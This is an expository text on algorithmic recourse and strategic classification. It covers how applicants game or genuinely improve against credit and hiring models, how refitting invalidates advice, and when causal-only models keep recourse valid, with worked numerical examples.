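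Secrecy and the large number of questions may explain why people did not give up their televisions. Banerjee and colleagues contrast this system with the window taxes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and Scotland, which treated windows as a sign of wealth. The rule was public and depended on one visible feature, so many owners boarded up their windows. This lowered their tax without changing their wealth, which is gaming in the strict sense. An explanation that names a single feature to change is more like the window tax than the Indonesian questionnaire.

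### Credit

Digital lenders usually keep their formulas secret, but people sometimes work them out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to create different phone histories and see which ones got loans. After several months, he took $30,000 from the lender in one day.

Ordinary borrowers also try to influence these decisions, though their behaviour is harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger loan among their five main reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Saving for this reason is still improvement if it makes them better able to repay. Depositing money shortly before applying and withdrawing it afterwards is closer to gaming, but would produce the same balance on the day of the application.

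In "piggybacking", a borrower pays to join a stranger's well-managed credit card account so that the account's history appears in the borrower's own credit file. The entry is genuine, so this is not misreporting in the narrow sense, but it is easier to classify as gaming because the payment does not make the borrower more likely to repay.

### People respond imperfectly

Much of the theory of strategic behaviour assumes that people know the decision rule exactly and respond optimally. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this assumption is misleading when the decision is yes or no. A perfectly rational applicant would either make the smallest change that gets them accepted or do nothing, because a change that falls short takes effort and brings no reward.

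In the running example, suppose an interview is worth 1 to every applicant, a unit of code activity costs 1, and a unit of training costs more than 2. Raising the prediction Ŷ by 0.5 takes one unit of code activity. Everyone with a prediction between −0.5 and 0, about 16% of all applicants, would therefore post just enough code to reach 0, and everyone else would change nothing. The company would see many applicants exactly at the threshold and none just below it.

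Real data often look different. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which showed no gap below 620 even though many lenders used that figure as a cutoff for their best rates. They acknowledge that this could be because lenders use different cutoffs or consider other information. The review website Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so owners have a reason to use fake reviews to push their average just over a rounding point. But there is no significant jump in the ratings at those points.

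New York's high school exit exams had a jump at the pass marks until 2012, because teachers were changing scores. The jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading. The jump in Colombia probably had a similar cause, since officials there could also write down any answers they liked. A sharp jump may mean that someone is editing the records, because few people can adjust their real behaviour so precisely.

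The Kenyan participants were not perfectly rational either. Using the costs they had measured, the researchers modelled how people would respond and predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary formula's error by about $4.12. The actual rise was 86 cents, roughly a fifth of that. The prediction was much closer for the adjusted formula, which gave people less reason to change their behaviour.

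Overestimating gaming can harm honest applicants. If the software company expected everyone to respond perfectly, it could raise the threshold to 0.5 and accept the same people as before. But applicants whose original predictions were between 0 and 0.5 would now have to post extra code to keep their interviews. They are another 16% of all applicants, and most of them are qualified. If half of them did not respond, the company would reject 8% of all applicants because they had not posted extra code. Jagadeesan and colleagues use "social burden" to mean the effort or expense qualified people need to be accepted. They prove that, across a wide range of assumptions about behaviour, planning for perfectly rational applicants leads to the rule with the highest social burden.

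They instead assume that each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some people then stop short of the threshold and others go further than they need to, so people cluster less tightly at the threshold. A company that expects such mistakes can set a more lenient threshold. If some applicants instead respond perfectly and others not at all, a threshold that the company repeatedly refits may never settle.

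### Published formulas and individual explanations

A recourse explanation reveals much less than the Kenyan formula did. An applicant who learns that two more units of code activity would get them an interview does not learn the model's weight on training or what other applicants need to do. But they do learn which direction to change in, which the Kenyan participants did not know when the formula was hidden. They also learn how far to go, so they are less likely to stop short of the threshold. For that applicant, the advice could encourage gaming more than the whole formula would, because they would have to interpret the formula themselves.

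The incentives differ too. Under the Kenyan formula, participants earned a little more for each additional call, and those who saw the formula received about $4 on average for the week. With recourse, people get nothing for partial progress, but someone who completes the change may get a job or a loan. People would therefore probably put in more effort than the Kenyan participants did, at least when the change is achievable. They would also have more reason to hire someone who knows the system. In Colombia, the people who exploited the formula were officials handling thousands of records, and an adviser with many clients could similarly infer much of a model from the explanations each client receives.

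None of these studies gave people counterfactual explanations or let them choose between gaming and improvement. The Kenyan participants, for example, could change how many calls they made but not the income the researchers had recorded for them. The results make it likely that rejected programmers would post more code if told that this would get them an interview, but they don't provide an estimate of how many would take the degree instead if the company offered both routes.

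## What happens to recourse when the model is refitted

If many rejected programmers post more code, the company will probably notice that its model has got worse, because it interviews the people who followed its advice and soon learns how well they program. Companies often refit their models on recent data like this. The first applicants to follow the advice get interviews, but the refitted model may reject anyone who makes the same change later or applies again.

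### Mass gaming in the running example

If every rejected applicant raises their code activity, Z, just enough to reach the threshold, the model accepts everyone. Only half of all applicants are qualified, so its accuracy falls from 83.3% to 50%.

The applicant who started at X = −1 and Z = −1 now has X = −1 and Z = 1. People with this record used to have a 50% chance of being qualified. But everyone with the same training whose code activity was below 1 now has this record too, and only about 12% of them are qualified. Any mixture of old and new data therefore gives a rate below 50%, so the most accurate refitted model rejects the applicant. It also rejects all the other followers, because each had a less than even chance of being qualified before posting the code, and posting it did not change that chance.

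A very flexible model could reject only the followers, because they all sit exactly on the old threshold. Real applicants would be more spread out, and many companies use simpler formulas. If the company refits a linear formula to everyone's new records by least squares, it gets approximately

Ŷ = X + 0.48Z − 0.47.

The old formula was Ŷ = 0.5X + 0.5Z. Code activity keeps most of its weight because it still indicates skill among the people who never gamed it. But among the followers, those with the least training now have the most code, so the new formula gives training twice its former weight to correct for this. The applicant at X = −1 and Z = 1 gets a prediction of −0.99, almost the same as their original prediction. The new formula rejects about 99% of the people who gamed.

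The refitted model also rejects some applicants who did not game the old one. Someone with X = −1 who had reached Z = 2 by programming for years has a 76% chance of being qualified. The old formula accepted them, but the new one rejects them with a score of −0.51. Later applicants with the same training need a code activity of about 3.1 to get an interview, up from 1.

Features that share a hidden cause with the target can fail in the same way. In the earlier insurance example, if all the other drivers buy minivans, the average accident risk among minivan owners rises from 7% to 10%, and a refitted model predicts 10% for everyone. The new owners lose the discount they bought minivans to get, and the defensive drivers who already owned minivans lose it too.

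### Why a safety margin does not help

Earlier researchers knew that refitting could invalidate recourse, but they mostly studied changes unrelated to the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, generated advice from one model, trained a second model on data from another time or place, and counted how often the second model rejected people who had followed the advice. They also argued that recourse requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail. The smallest change that works takes a person only just past the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold can lead to rejection.

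This suggests advising people to go further than they need to. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues survey methods that do this and others designed to keep advice valid when the model changes. Most of these methods assume that the change is small or comes from a slightly different sample of data. A margin is a reasonable protection against that kind of change, but it does not protect someone who games the model, because extra code activity adds nothing to their skill. If everyone who followed the advice posted twice as much code as they needed to, the company would find them as unqualified as before and refit the model accordingly.

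### Performative validity

König and colleagues call recourse performative because giving the advice can change the data that the advice was based on. They describe the data for the refitted model as a mixture:

α × (the original population) + (1 − α) × (the rejected applicants after acting on their advice).

Advice is performatively valid for a group of records if, for every α from 0 to 1, the most accurate model for the mixture accepts every record in the group that the original model accepted. The definition is demanding because the advice must still work no matter how many followers are in the new data. It also assumes the company keeps the same cutoff, such as a 50% chance of being qualified.

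Their main result gives a condition under which refitting changes nothing for the records that the original model accepted. Take two people with the same record, one of whom reached it by following advice while the other had it already. The model's estimates for accepted records stay the same exactly when

P(qualified | current features, followed advice) = P(qualified | current features, did not).

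People who did not act have the same features and outcomes as before, so the original estimate is still right for them. If it is also right for people who followed the advice, it is right for any mixture of the two groups. If followers are qualified less often than others with the same record, the refitted estimate falls, possibly below the cutoff. They can also be qualified more often, in which case the estimate rises and the advice remains valid. The condition is therefore sufficient for validity but not necessary.

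König and colleagues then traced the routes in the causal graph by which following advice could carry information about the target beyond what the new features show. If no hidden factor influences two of the variables, there are only two:

- The action changes an effect of the target, as when an applicant posts more code.
- An effect of the target influences who receives advice or what the advice is, as when the company rejects people partly because they have posted little code.

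The assumption about hidden factors excludes the minivan example, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The second route remains even if a company stops advising people to post code and recommends only degrees. As long as its model uses code activity to decide whom to reject, the people who receive the advice are a selected group, and they may differ from other graduates in ways that their new records do not show.

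### When advice to take a degree fails

König and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified version of the software company. Half of the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, which the company cannot observe. Someone without a degree is qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and someone with a degree is qualified if it is above 0.45, so getting a degree slightly raises the chance of being qualified. Among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are active on GitHub, while everyone with a degree is active.

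| Degree | Active on GitHub | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | Reject |
| No | Yes | 100% | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | Accept |

The model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and their autonomy is between 0 and 0.55. Suppose the company advises them to get a degree, and they do. Those with autonomy above 0.45 are now qualified, which is 0.10/0.55 of the group, or about 18%. They all have the same record as the other graduates, 55% of whom are qualified.

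If a fifth of the people with this record are followers, the share who are qualified is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%, or 47.6%. This is below the 50% cutoff, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one before the company gave any advice. This happens once followers make up about 14% of the graduates.

The degree raised these applicants' chance of being qualified from zero to 18%, so they did not game the model. The advice failed because the original model's estimate of 55% came from graduates with all levels of autonomy, while the company had given the advice only to people whose inactivity on GitHub showed that they had little autonomy. Once they had degrees, they were as active as everyone else, so their GitHub activity no longer showed that they had less autonomy.

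The example proves that advising people only on causes does not guarantee validity. It is less damaging to the idea of improvement than it may seem, because an 18% chance of being qualified is a poor result for someone who has completed a degree. A company that checked whether the degree would give these particular applicants an even chance would not have recommended it. (Improvement-focused recourse makes a check of this kind.)

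### Two assumptions that restore validity

König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice that doesn't involve changing effects is performatively valid, even though the model still uses effects to make decisions.

In the first setting, the unobserved influences on the target and its effects are drawn again before the person reapplies. An example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. Staff assess the patient's risk of self-harm from a general risk score and a quick examination of that day's mood. The unobserved influences might be the weather and the choice of questions, which will both be different tomorrow. A rejection today therefore gives no information about tomorrow's risk beyond what the general score already provides. Acting on the effect still fails in this setting. If patients learn to give better answers in the examination, it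 becomes less informative, and the refitted model rejects those with an unfavourable general score.

The second condition is that the unobserved influences stay the same and the features always reveal them to the same extent. More precisely, the noise in the target and the noise in its effect must combine into a single quantity that can be calculated from the features. In the running example, code activity is training plus both noise terms, so Z − X equals U₂ + U₃. The applicant at X = −1 and Z = −1 has a difference of 0. Training by one unit moves them to X = 0 and Z = 0, which leaves the difference at 0. The new record contains all the information the old one did about their unobserved qualities, so their earlier rejection adds nothing. If they post two units of code instead, the difference becomes 2, which wrongly suggests a talented programmer with little training.

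The degree example violates both conditions. Autonomy stays the same, and GitHub activity reveals it only among people who have no degree.

Many real cases probably lie between the two. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam, is advised to attend office hours, and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is the same the second time, but their sleep and stress may differ. Earlier causal methods treated the result of recourse as what would have happened to the same person under identical unobserved conditions. Plečko and colleagues instead allow these conditions to change between the two attempts while remaining related, and propose learning how closely related they are from records of the same people before and after they act.

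Validity can fail in the intermediate case even when it holds at both extremes. Suppose that in the running example an applicant's talent, U₂, persists, but the luck that affects their code activity, U₃, is drawn afresh. An applicant with X = −2 and Z = −3 is advised to increase their training by 2.5 units, and does. They now have X = 0.5, and their new code activity is Z = −0.5. Half of the other people with this record are qualified, but this applicant has only a 39% chance of being qualified. Their code activity has twice been one unit lower than their training would suggest, which is stronger evidence of low talent than a single such result. A model refitted only on current records would average applicants like this one with the others who have the same record, and reject both groups.

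### Experiments on refitting

König and colleagues tested the theory in six simulations, each with one cause and one effect of the target. Five used invented equations of different forms. The sixth predicted students' first-year college grades, using a linear causal model fitted to real admissions data. They generated advice for rejected applicants, calculated what would happen if all of the applicants followed it, and refitted the model.

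A third of the records for the refitted model came from people who had followed the advice. The other two thirds came from before anyone acted, split equally between those same people and applicants whom the model had accepted. (The paper's notation is inconsistent here. Its definition uses α for the share of old data, which would be 2/3, but its account of the experiments gives α = 1/3 as the share of new data.)

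The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of followers who were accepted changed when the refitted model replaced the original. The ranges cover two versions of causal recourse, one that uses the full structural causal model and one that needs only the causal graph.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
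| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

Improvement-focused recourse did better than the theory guarantees, since three of the invented settings do not meet the second condition and the noise stayed the same in all six. In the cubic setting, one version of this recourse did change the relationship between features and target, but the change favoured the people who followed the recommendations.

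The large falls are good evidence that acting on effects can make advice worthless after one refit, but they don't show how often this would happen in practice. König and colleagues deliberately assigned a lower cost to changing the effect than to changing the cause, which led the standard methods to recommend gaming. Every rejected applicant in the simulations also followed the advice. Even with gaming, two of the three standard methods had almost no fall in the nonlinear multiplicative setting, so a change in what a feature predicts does not always move people across the cutoff.

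### Lower accuracy without gaming

Recourse can make a model less accurate even when everyone who follows it really improves. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares two extreme cases. In the "defiant" case, people change their features but their chance of a good outcome stays the same. This is gaming, but Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word because people may follow the advice in good faith. In the "compliant" case, people's chance of a good outcome becomes what the original data imply for their new features. In the running example, raising training is compliant and raising code activity is defiant.

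They prove that if the original model is the most accurate one possible, and the advice takes people only as far as its threshold, errors increase in both cases. In the compliant case,

new error rate = old error rate + q/2 − r,

where q is the share of the population that the model rejects and that then follows the advice, and r is the share that does so and was already qualified. In the running example the old error rate is 1/6. If everyone follows the advice, q is 1/2 and r is 1/12, so the new error rate is 1/3.

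| | Model's decisions correct | Applicants qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | 83.3% | 50% |
| All rejected applicants raise code activity | 50% | 50% |
| All rejected applicants raise training | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The model correctly classified most of the people it rejected, but after they train, it correctly classifies only half of them. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) explains that a model's uncertainty near its threshold normally does little harm because few people are there, but recourse moves many people to the threshold.

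Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate. By this measure, mass training harms the company, even though a sixth of all applicants have become qualified engineers and nobody has become less skilled. The measure is more reasonable for a lender. Although more applicants are qualified, the share who are accepted without being qualified also rises, from one in twelve to one in three, and people who default on loans are often worse off than if the bank had refused them.

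The result also depends on the advice taking applicants only as far as the threshold. If every rejected applicant in the running example did one unit more training than the minimum, 92% of them would be qualified and the model would be right for 87.7% of all applicants, more than before it gave any advice. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that advice could avoid the problem by accounting for people's real chances, but say that existing methods were not designed to do so.

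The researchers tested the compliant case with ten kinds of model. On two of three synthetic datasets, error rates rose for all ten. On the third, most differences were within the margin of error, but the error rate for logistic regression fell from 52% to 36%, because its linear boundary had fit the original data so badly that it did worse than guessing. On census data, error rates rose in most tests, for example from 21% to 30% for logistic regression with Wachter et al.'s method. With the same method, the error rate for gradient-boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%. In all the tests on real data, the researchers had to use another model to estimate the outcomes of people who followed the advice, since nobody had actually followed it.

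### Repeated refitting

So far the company has refitted its model once, using followers' true outcomes. But some outcomes take years to appear, and a lender may treat everyone it has approved as a good borrower until they default. Refitting on those labels can have the opposite effect. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds in which 5% of the people still in the rejected class followed advice. They then trained the model further in each round on data that counted those people as successes. The threshold moved towards the rejected group, so advice became easier to follow, and people who had never received any could also be accepted.

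The models became worse at classifying people who had not taken part. On a synthetic dataset with overlapping classes, even the least damaging methods lowered the F-score, which penalises both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, by about 5 to 10 points. The final models classified up to a quarter of people differently from the originals. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that a university in this position might find more of its students failing and stop offering recourse, which would harm later applicants.

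Refitting on true outcomes doesn't always settle on one model either. If a company refits only on its latest data and gives code activity so little weight that nobody bothers to game it, activity becomes a good sign of skill again. The next refit restores its weight, and gaming resumes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if refitting it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. According to König and colleagues, advice from a stable model is also performatively valid, but valid advice does not require a stable model.

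Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, studied when repeated refitting reaches a stable model. They assumed a linear model and people who weigh a higher score against the effort of achieving it. They proved that refitting settles if people respond weakly enough, and that the responses must be even weaker when changes to one feature have large effects on others. In their simulations, refitting settled within a few rounds on data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, at every strength of response they tried. On a partly synthetic loan dataset, it failed to settle when responses were strong. The proof has little practical use because it covers only responses millions of times weaker than those at which refitting settled in the simulations.

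A stable model can still encourage gaming. Stability means only that the company's data already reflect how people respond to the model, and they may be responding by changing whatever is easiest to change. In the simulations by Avasarala and colleagues, people responding to the stable model mostly changed features late in the causal chain when those features were easy to change.

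## Models that use only causal features

In König and colleagues' analysis of refitting, advice can become invalid in two ways, and both involve an effect of the target. Either people change the effect, or the company uses it to decide whom to reject. A company can avoid both by leaving effects out and using a causal-only model, whose inputs all cause the target. For the software company, the model would use training, X, and ignore code activity, Z. Applicants could still install a script that posts code every day, but they would gain nothing from it.

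### The remedy in the running example

Skill is training plus independent noise, so the best estimate of skill from training alone is Ŷ = X. The company accepts everyone with X ≥ 0. The correlation between X and Y is 1/√2, so this rule is right for 1/2 + arcsin(1/√2)/π = 75% of applicants.

Suppose every rejected applicant trains until X = 0. Their skill then equals the noise term U₂, which is positive half the time. Three quarters of the people the model had already accepted are qualified. The qualified share of all applicants is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × ¾, or 62.5%. The model now accepts everyone, so its accuracy is also 62.5%.

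| | Model's decisions correct | Applicants qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, before anyone acts | 83.3% | 50% |
| Full model, all rejected applicants post code | 50% | 50% |
| Causal-only model, before anyone acts | 75% | 50% |
| Causal-only model, all rejected applicants train | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The causal-only model starts out less accurate than the full model but ends up more accurate if people would have gamed the full model. If they would have trained anyway, the full model is more accurate in both columns, at 66.7%.

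Refitting the causal-only model does not change its cutoff. Someone with X = 0 has an even chance of being qualified whether they started at that value or reached it by training, because training did not change their U₂ and the company did not use anything related to U₂ when it rejected them. For the same reason, the advice to take a degree works better with a causal-only model. In the earlier example, only 18% of the people who followed that advice became qualified, because the company had selected them by their inactivity on GitHub. A model that looks only at degrees would reject everyone without one, whatever their level of autonomy. If they all took a degree, 55% would be qualified, the same share as among existing graduates.

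A safety margin also works for this model. Rejected applicants who trained one unit beyond the cutoff would have an 84% chance of being qualified, whereas doubling the amount of posted code did not raise their chance.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of restricting models to causal features does not seem to have a single inventor. The journal version of the recourse survey, Karimi (2022), discusses people who exaggerate their attributes after learning how a system decides. It suggests that a regulator could audit at random, or require companies to offer each person several recommendations. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. A model that uses only causal features would ease that tension, because applicants who knew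 the rule could honestly satisfy it only by improving, so the company would have less to fear from revealing it.

The idea draws on two other lines of research, one on prediction when conditions change and one on strategic behaviour. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to work from 2016 onwards by Jonas Peters and others, which showed that a model based on causes has limited error however the distribution of its inputs changes. Miller and colleagues contributed to the second by linking good incentives to causal knowledge. By 2021, König and colleagues were describing the research on strategic behaviour as adapting the model in ways that reduce its predictive performance, and presenting their own approach to recourse as a way to avoid that loss. They later cited Shavit and colleagues for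 the point that the goals of encouraging improvement, predicting accurately and recovering the true causal mechanism conflict except in special cases.

Avasarala and colleagues use a milder remedy. They keep every feature but fit the model to data that include people's expected responses and the effects of those responses on the target. They report that this reduces the incentive to game non-causal features.

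### What changes when people respond

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) work out how people's responses change the data for different sets of features. They divide the features the company can see into causal ones and "correlative" ones, which do not affect the outcome but are correlated with hidden causes of it.

If a model uses only correlative features, people's responses to it change both how common each record is and what it indicates about the target. In the running example, a rule based on code activity alone would be right for 80.4% of applicants, which is better than a rule based on training alone. But once people post code to get interviews, a given level of activity indicates less skill than before. Because posting code doesn't change anyone's skill, a company that knows how people respond can work out the new relationship between activity and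 skill from its old data.

If a model uses only causal features, and these are independent of the hidden causes, only the first kind of change occurs. More people have high values of X, but each value indicates the same chance of being qualified as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The argument is short. Write u for a person's hidden causes. Then

P(qualified | x) = the share of people whose u, combined with x, makes them qualified.

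Someone who moves from x to x′ keeps the same hidden causes u. If u is independent of x, the people who arrive at x′ have the same mix of hidden causes as the people already there, and so the same chance of being qualified.

If a model uses both causal and non-causal features, the relationship between features and target can change in a way that depends on the model, because the model determines which people end up with which feature values.

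Góis and colleagues summarise the result for causal features without stating any further condition. But the result can fail without independence from the hidden causes, which is a strong condition.

Covariate shift can still cause errors. The relationship between training and skill may hold at every level of training, but the company knows it only at levels that past applicants had. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this problem on spam data by altering one causal feature so that more of it helped within the range of the original data and hurt beyond it. They trained a model that anticipated how people would move but assumed outcomes would stay the same. Its expected accuracy was 91.2% and its actual accuracy was 84.0%, largely because 7.2% of people went from a good outcome to a bad one by following its incentives.

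In one of their invented datasets, people had good outcomes only while their causal feature stayed in its original range. Any rule that led them to change it made them worse off, and the best rule used only the non-causal feature. Few real causes are this sensitive to change, but many stop helping beyond some point. An employer whose past applicants all had between zero and five years of training has no evidence about the effect of a tenth year.

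Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested a causal-only model on card fraud and spam data over ten rounds of refitting. They simulated people's responses and determined the outcomes with a function fitted to the real data. The causal-only model improved over time, while a model refitted on all the features was unstable and got worse on the spam data. But the researchers' own algorithm, which keeps the non-causal features and models both the responses and their effects on outcomes, improved considerably more than the causal-only model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that causal features make refitting more stable, but it does not suggest that discarding all other features is a company's best option.

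### A cutoff that leaves no errors

Góis and colleagues prove the strongest result in favour of causal-only models. They assume a graph in which the causal features and an unobserved variable U both influence the target, and U also influences the non-causal features. In their example, income affects whether someone repays a loan, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status influences both. The graph excludes effects of the target, such as code activity, but this does not matter for a causal-only model because it ignores them.

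In the first part of their analysis, the causal features and U together fully determine whether someone is qualified. At some values of the causal features, the answer depends on U, and the researchers call these values ambiguous. They make three main assumptions:

- Raising the causal features never makes anyone less qualified. (For a feature such as debt, lowering it plays this role.)
- Anyone with an ambiguous record could become qualified for certain by a change of limited size.
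- The cost of a change is the distance between the old and new features, and each person will spend up to a budget δ to be accepted.

The company then accepts only people at or beyond the upper edge of the ambiguous region. If δ is large enough for everyone in the region to reach that edge, this rule makes no errors once people have responded. People beyond the edge are qualified whatever their U. People in the region become qualified when they move to the edge. People below the region either stay where they are, and the company correctly rejects them, or move to the edge and become qualified too. A larger δ only increases the number who move to the edge, so the company does not need to know its exact value.

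The paper includes an example with one causal feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1. U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a person is qualified if

X_c + 0.5U ≥ 0.

Values of X_c from −0.5 up to 0 are ambiguous, so the company sets its cutoff at 0. Before anyone responds, it wrongly rejects 12.5% of people. If everyone is willing to raise X_c by up to 0.5, those in the ambiguous range move to 0 and become qualified. The company then accepts 75% of people, all of them qualified, and rejects only unqualified people.

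For comparison, Góis and colleagues take the linear rule that was most accurate on the old data. This rule also uses a non-causal feature, X_s. With the same budget of 0.5, it accepts 87% of people, and 16% of the whole population are unqualified but accepted.

Gaming does not cause the damage in this example. The rule gives X_s less than a quarter of the weight of X_c, and both cost the same to change, so everyone who responds raises X_c. They stop too early because the cutoff is too low. A causal-only model can fail in the same way. On the old data, every cutoff on X_c between −0.5 and 0 is equally accurate. If the company chose −0.5, everyone would reach it, and 25% of the population would be unqualified but accepted. Avoiding errors therefore depends on choosing the right cutoff, and a company that only deletes its non-causal features and refits is not guaranteed to find it.

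The case for the causal-only model is weaker when people are less willing to change. In the example, the cutoff at 0 remains the best linear rule for any budget above 1/3. Below that, too many qualified people cannot reach the cutoff within their budget, and the best rule also uses X_s. With a budget of 0.2, the causal-only rule misclassifies 7.5% of people, and the best linear rule misclassifies about 6.3%.

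The running example has no upper edge, because no amount of training can rule out a very low U₂. A higher cutoff still helps. Suppose each applicant will do at most one extra unit of training to get an interview. After people respond, the causal-only model is right for 69.2% of them with a cutoff of 0 and 80.8% with a cutoff of 1. The best cutoff, about 0.86, gives 81.2%, which is better than the 75% the model achieved before anyone responded.

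Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a general version of this for a single feature. The best cutoff lies between the one for people who do not respond and the one for people who only game. They assume that the relationship between features and outcomes in the old data still holds after people change any of their features, so the company does not have to separate causal features from non-causal ones. That assumption is reasonable for training in this example but wrong for code activity, so it is safest for companies that have already separated them.

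### Missing information and transfer error

In the second part of their analysis, Góis and colleagues drop the assumption that the causal features and U fully determine the outcome. They measure a model's performance by cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on how much probability the model gave to what actually happened. If it gave probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. They consider a model fitted to old data and split its average penalty, after people respond, into three parts:

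penalty = missing-information error + transfer error + remaining randomness.

The definitions of the first two parts use a hypothetical second model, which has the same features but is fitted to data from after people responded. The missing-information error is the part of this model's loss that comes from not having U as an input. The transfer error is the additional loss from using the old model instead. The remaining randomness is the uncertainty that would exist even if U were known.

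A causal-only model has zero transfer error because the relationship between the causal features and the outcome has not changed, so the best model for the old data is also the best for the new data. Its missing-information error is how much more U would reveal about the outcome once the causal features are known, which is at most the entropy of U, H(U). The total penalty is therefore at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the outcome given the features.

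A full model has less missing information, because its non-causal features carry some information about U and may still do so after people change them. But its transfer error has no upper limit.

This contrast is less dramatic than it sounds. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance always has a penalty of exactly one bit. If U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, H(U) is also one bit, so the bound for causal-only models guarantees nothing better than guessing. The zero transfer error is more useful because it means the causal-only model's probabilities remain correct.

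Whether a full model's loss has an upper limit also depends on the cutoff. People who do just enough to pass a 50% cutoff all get a prediction of 50%, and the penalty for each is one bit whether or not they are qualified. The software company's loss from them is therefore limited. If a lender requires a 99% chance of repayment and someone games their way to that cutoff and then defaults, the penalty is 6.6 bits. At a cutoff of 99.9%, it would be about 10 bits. Góis and colleagues show that the transfer error grows without limit as the cutoff approaches certainty, so strict lenders have more reason than most to worry about non-causal features.

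### Simulations of causal-only models

Góis and colleagues tested both parts of the theory on simulated data with one causal and one non-causal feature. They tried many combinations of weights and kept the rule that made the fewest errors after people had responded to it. As the budget grew, the best rule put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none.

They also chose rules for one budget and tested them on people with a larger one. The causal-only rule made about as many errors as expected, while the rule that could use both features made more. This matters because a company can only guess how much people will change their features, and an applicant who badly needs a loan may change theirs more than anyone in its records did.

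In another simulation, they fitted both kinds of model to old data and varied how hard each feature was to change. The full model did far worse than the causal-only one when the non-causal feature was much easier to change, and slightly better when the causal feature was much easier. At least with the numbers in this simulation, a company that does not know which feature is easier to change would risk more by keeping the non-causal feature than by dropping it. Dropping a more informative non-causal feature would reduce performance more.

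The researchers then repeated the tests with real incomes and ages from a credit dataset and found the same patterns. They treated income as the causal feature and age as the non-causal one, and invented the hidden cause and the outcomes. The simulated applicants could respond by changing their age, but real applicants could only misreport it. These tests show that the results do not depend on the shape of the invented distributions, but they are weak evidence about how real borrowers would behave.

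### Hidden causes of causal features

In all these simulations, the hidden variable does not affect the causal feature. That assumption is doubtful in the researchers' lending example, because socioeconomic status surely affects income as well as education.

A variation on the running example shows what happens then. Let W stand for motivation, which the company cannot observe. Motivated people train more, and they also learn more outside their training:

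X = W + U₁
Y = X + W + U₂

W and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Training is still a real cause of skill, since one more unit of X adds one unit to Y. But in the company's data, people with more training are also more motivated. X has variance 2 and its covariance with Y is 3, so the best estimate of skill is

Ŷ = 1.5X.

An extra unit of training raises the prediction by 1.5 but raises skill by only 1. The other 0.5 reflects the motivation that usually accompanies training, and people who train because the company advised it do not gain that motivation.

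An applicant with X = −1 has an 11% chance of being qualified. If they train until X = 0, the model's estimate rises to 50%, but their real chance rises only to 34%. If every rejected applicant does the same, a third of them will be qualified, up from a sixth but short of the half that the model predicts. The causal-only model therefore no longer gives correct probabilities, and its accuracy drops from 83.3% to 58.3%. Its advice no longer lasts either, because after a refit the model would reject people with X = 0.

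Raising the cutoff does not fully solve this. Someone who starts at X = −1 has to reach 0.5 to have an even chance of being qualified, while someone who starts at −2 has to reach 1. A company that sees only their current training cannot tell where each person started.

If the company could measure motivation, it could add W to the model as another causal feature, and both would get their true weight of 1. Without that, removing non-causal features can make the problem worse. Suppose the company also records how promptly applicants answer its emails, V = W + U₄, where U₄ is another independent noise term with variance 1. Promptness does not make anyone a better engineer, but it does carry information about motivation. With both features the best estimate is

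Ŷ = 1.33X + 0.33V,

in which the weight on training is closer to its true effect. Dropping V because it is not causal pushes the weight on X back up to 1.5. The company has then removed an opportunity for gaming, since anyone can answer emails quickly, but it also exaggerates the benefit of training.

A hidden cause can reverse the sign of a causal feature's weight. Struggling students are more likely to hire a tutor. If this tendency is strong enough, a model that predicts grades from hours of tutoring will give tutoring a negative weight, and the recourse for a rejected student will be to stop tutoring. Following it would harm the student because tutoring, a causal feature, raises grades.

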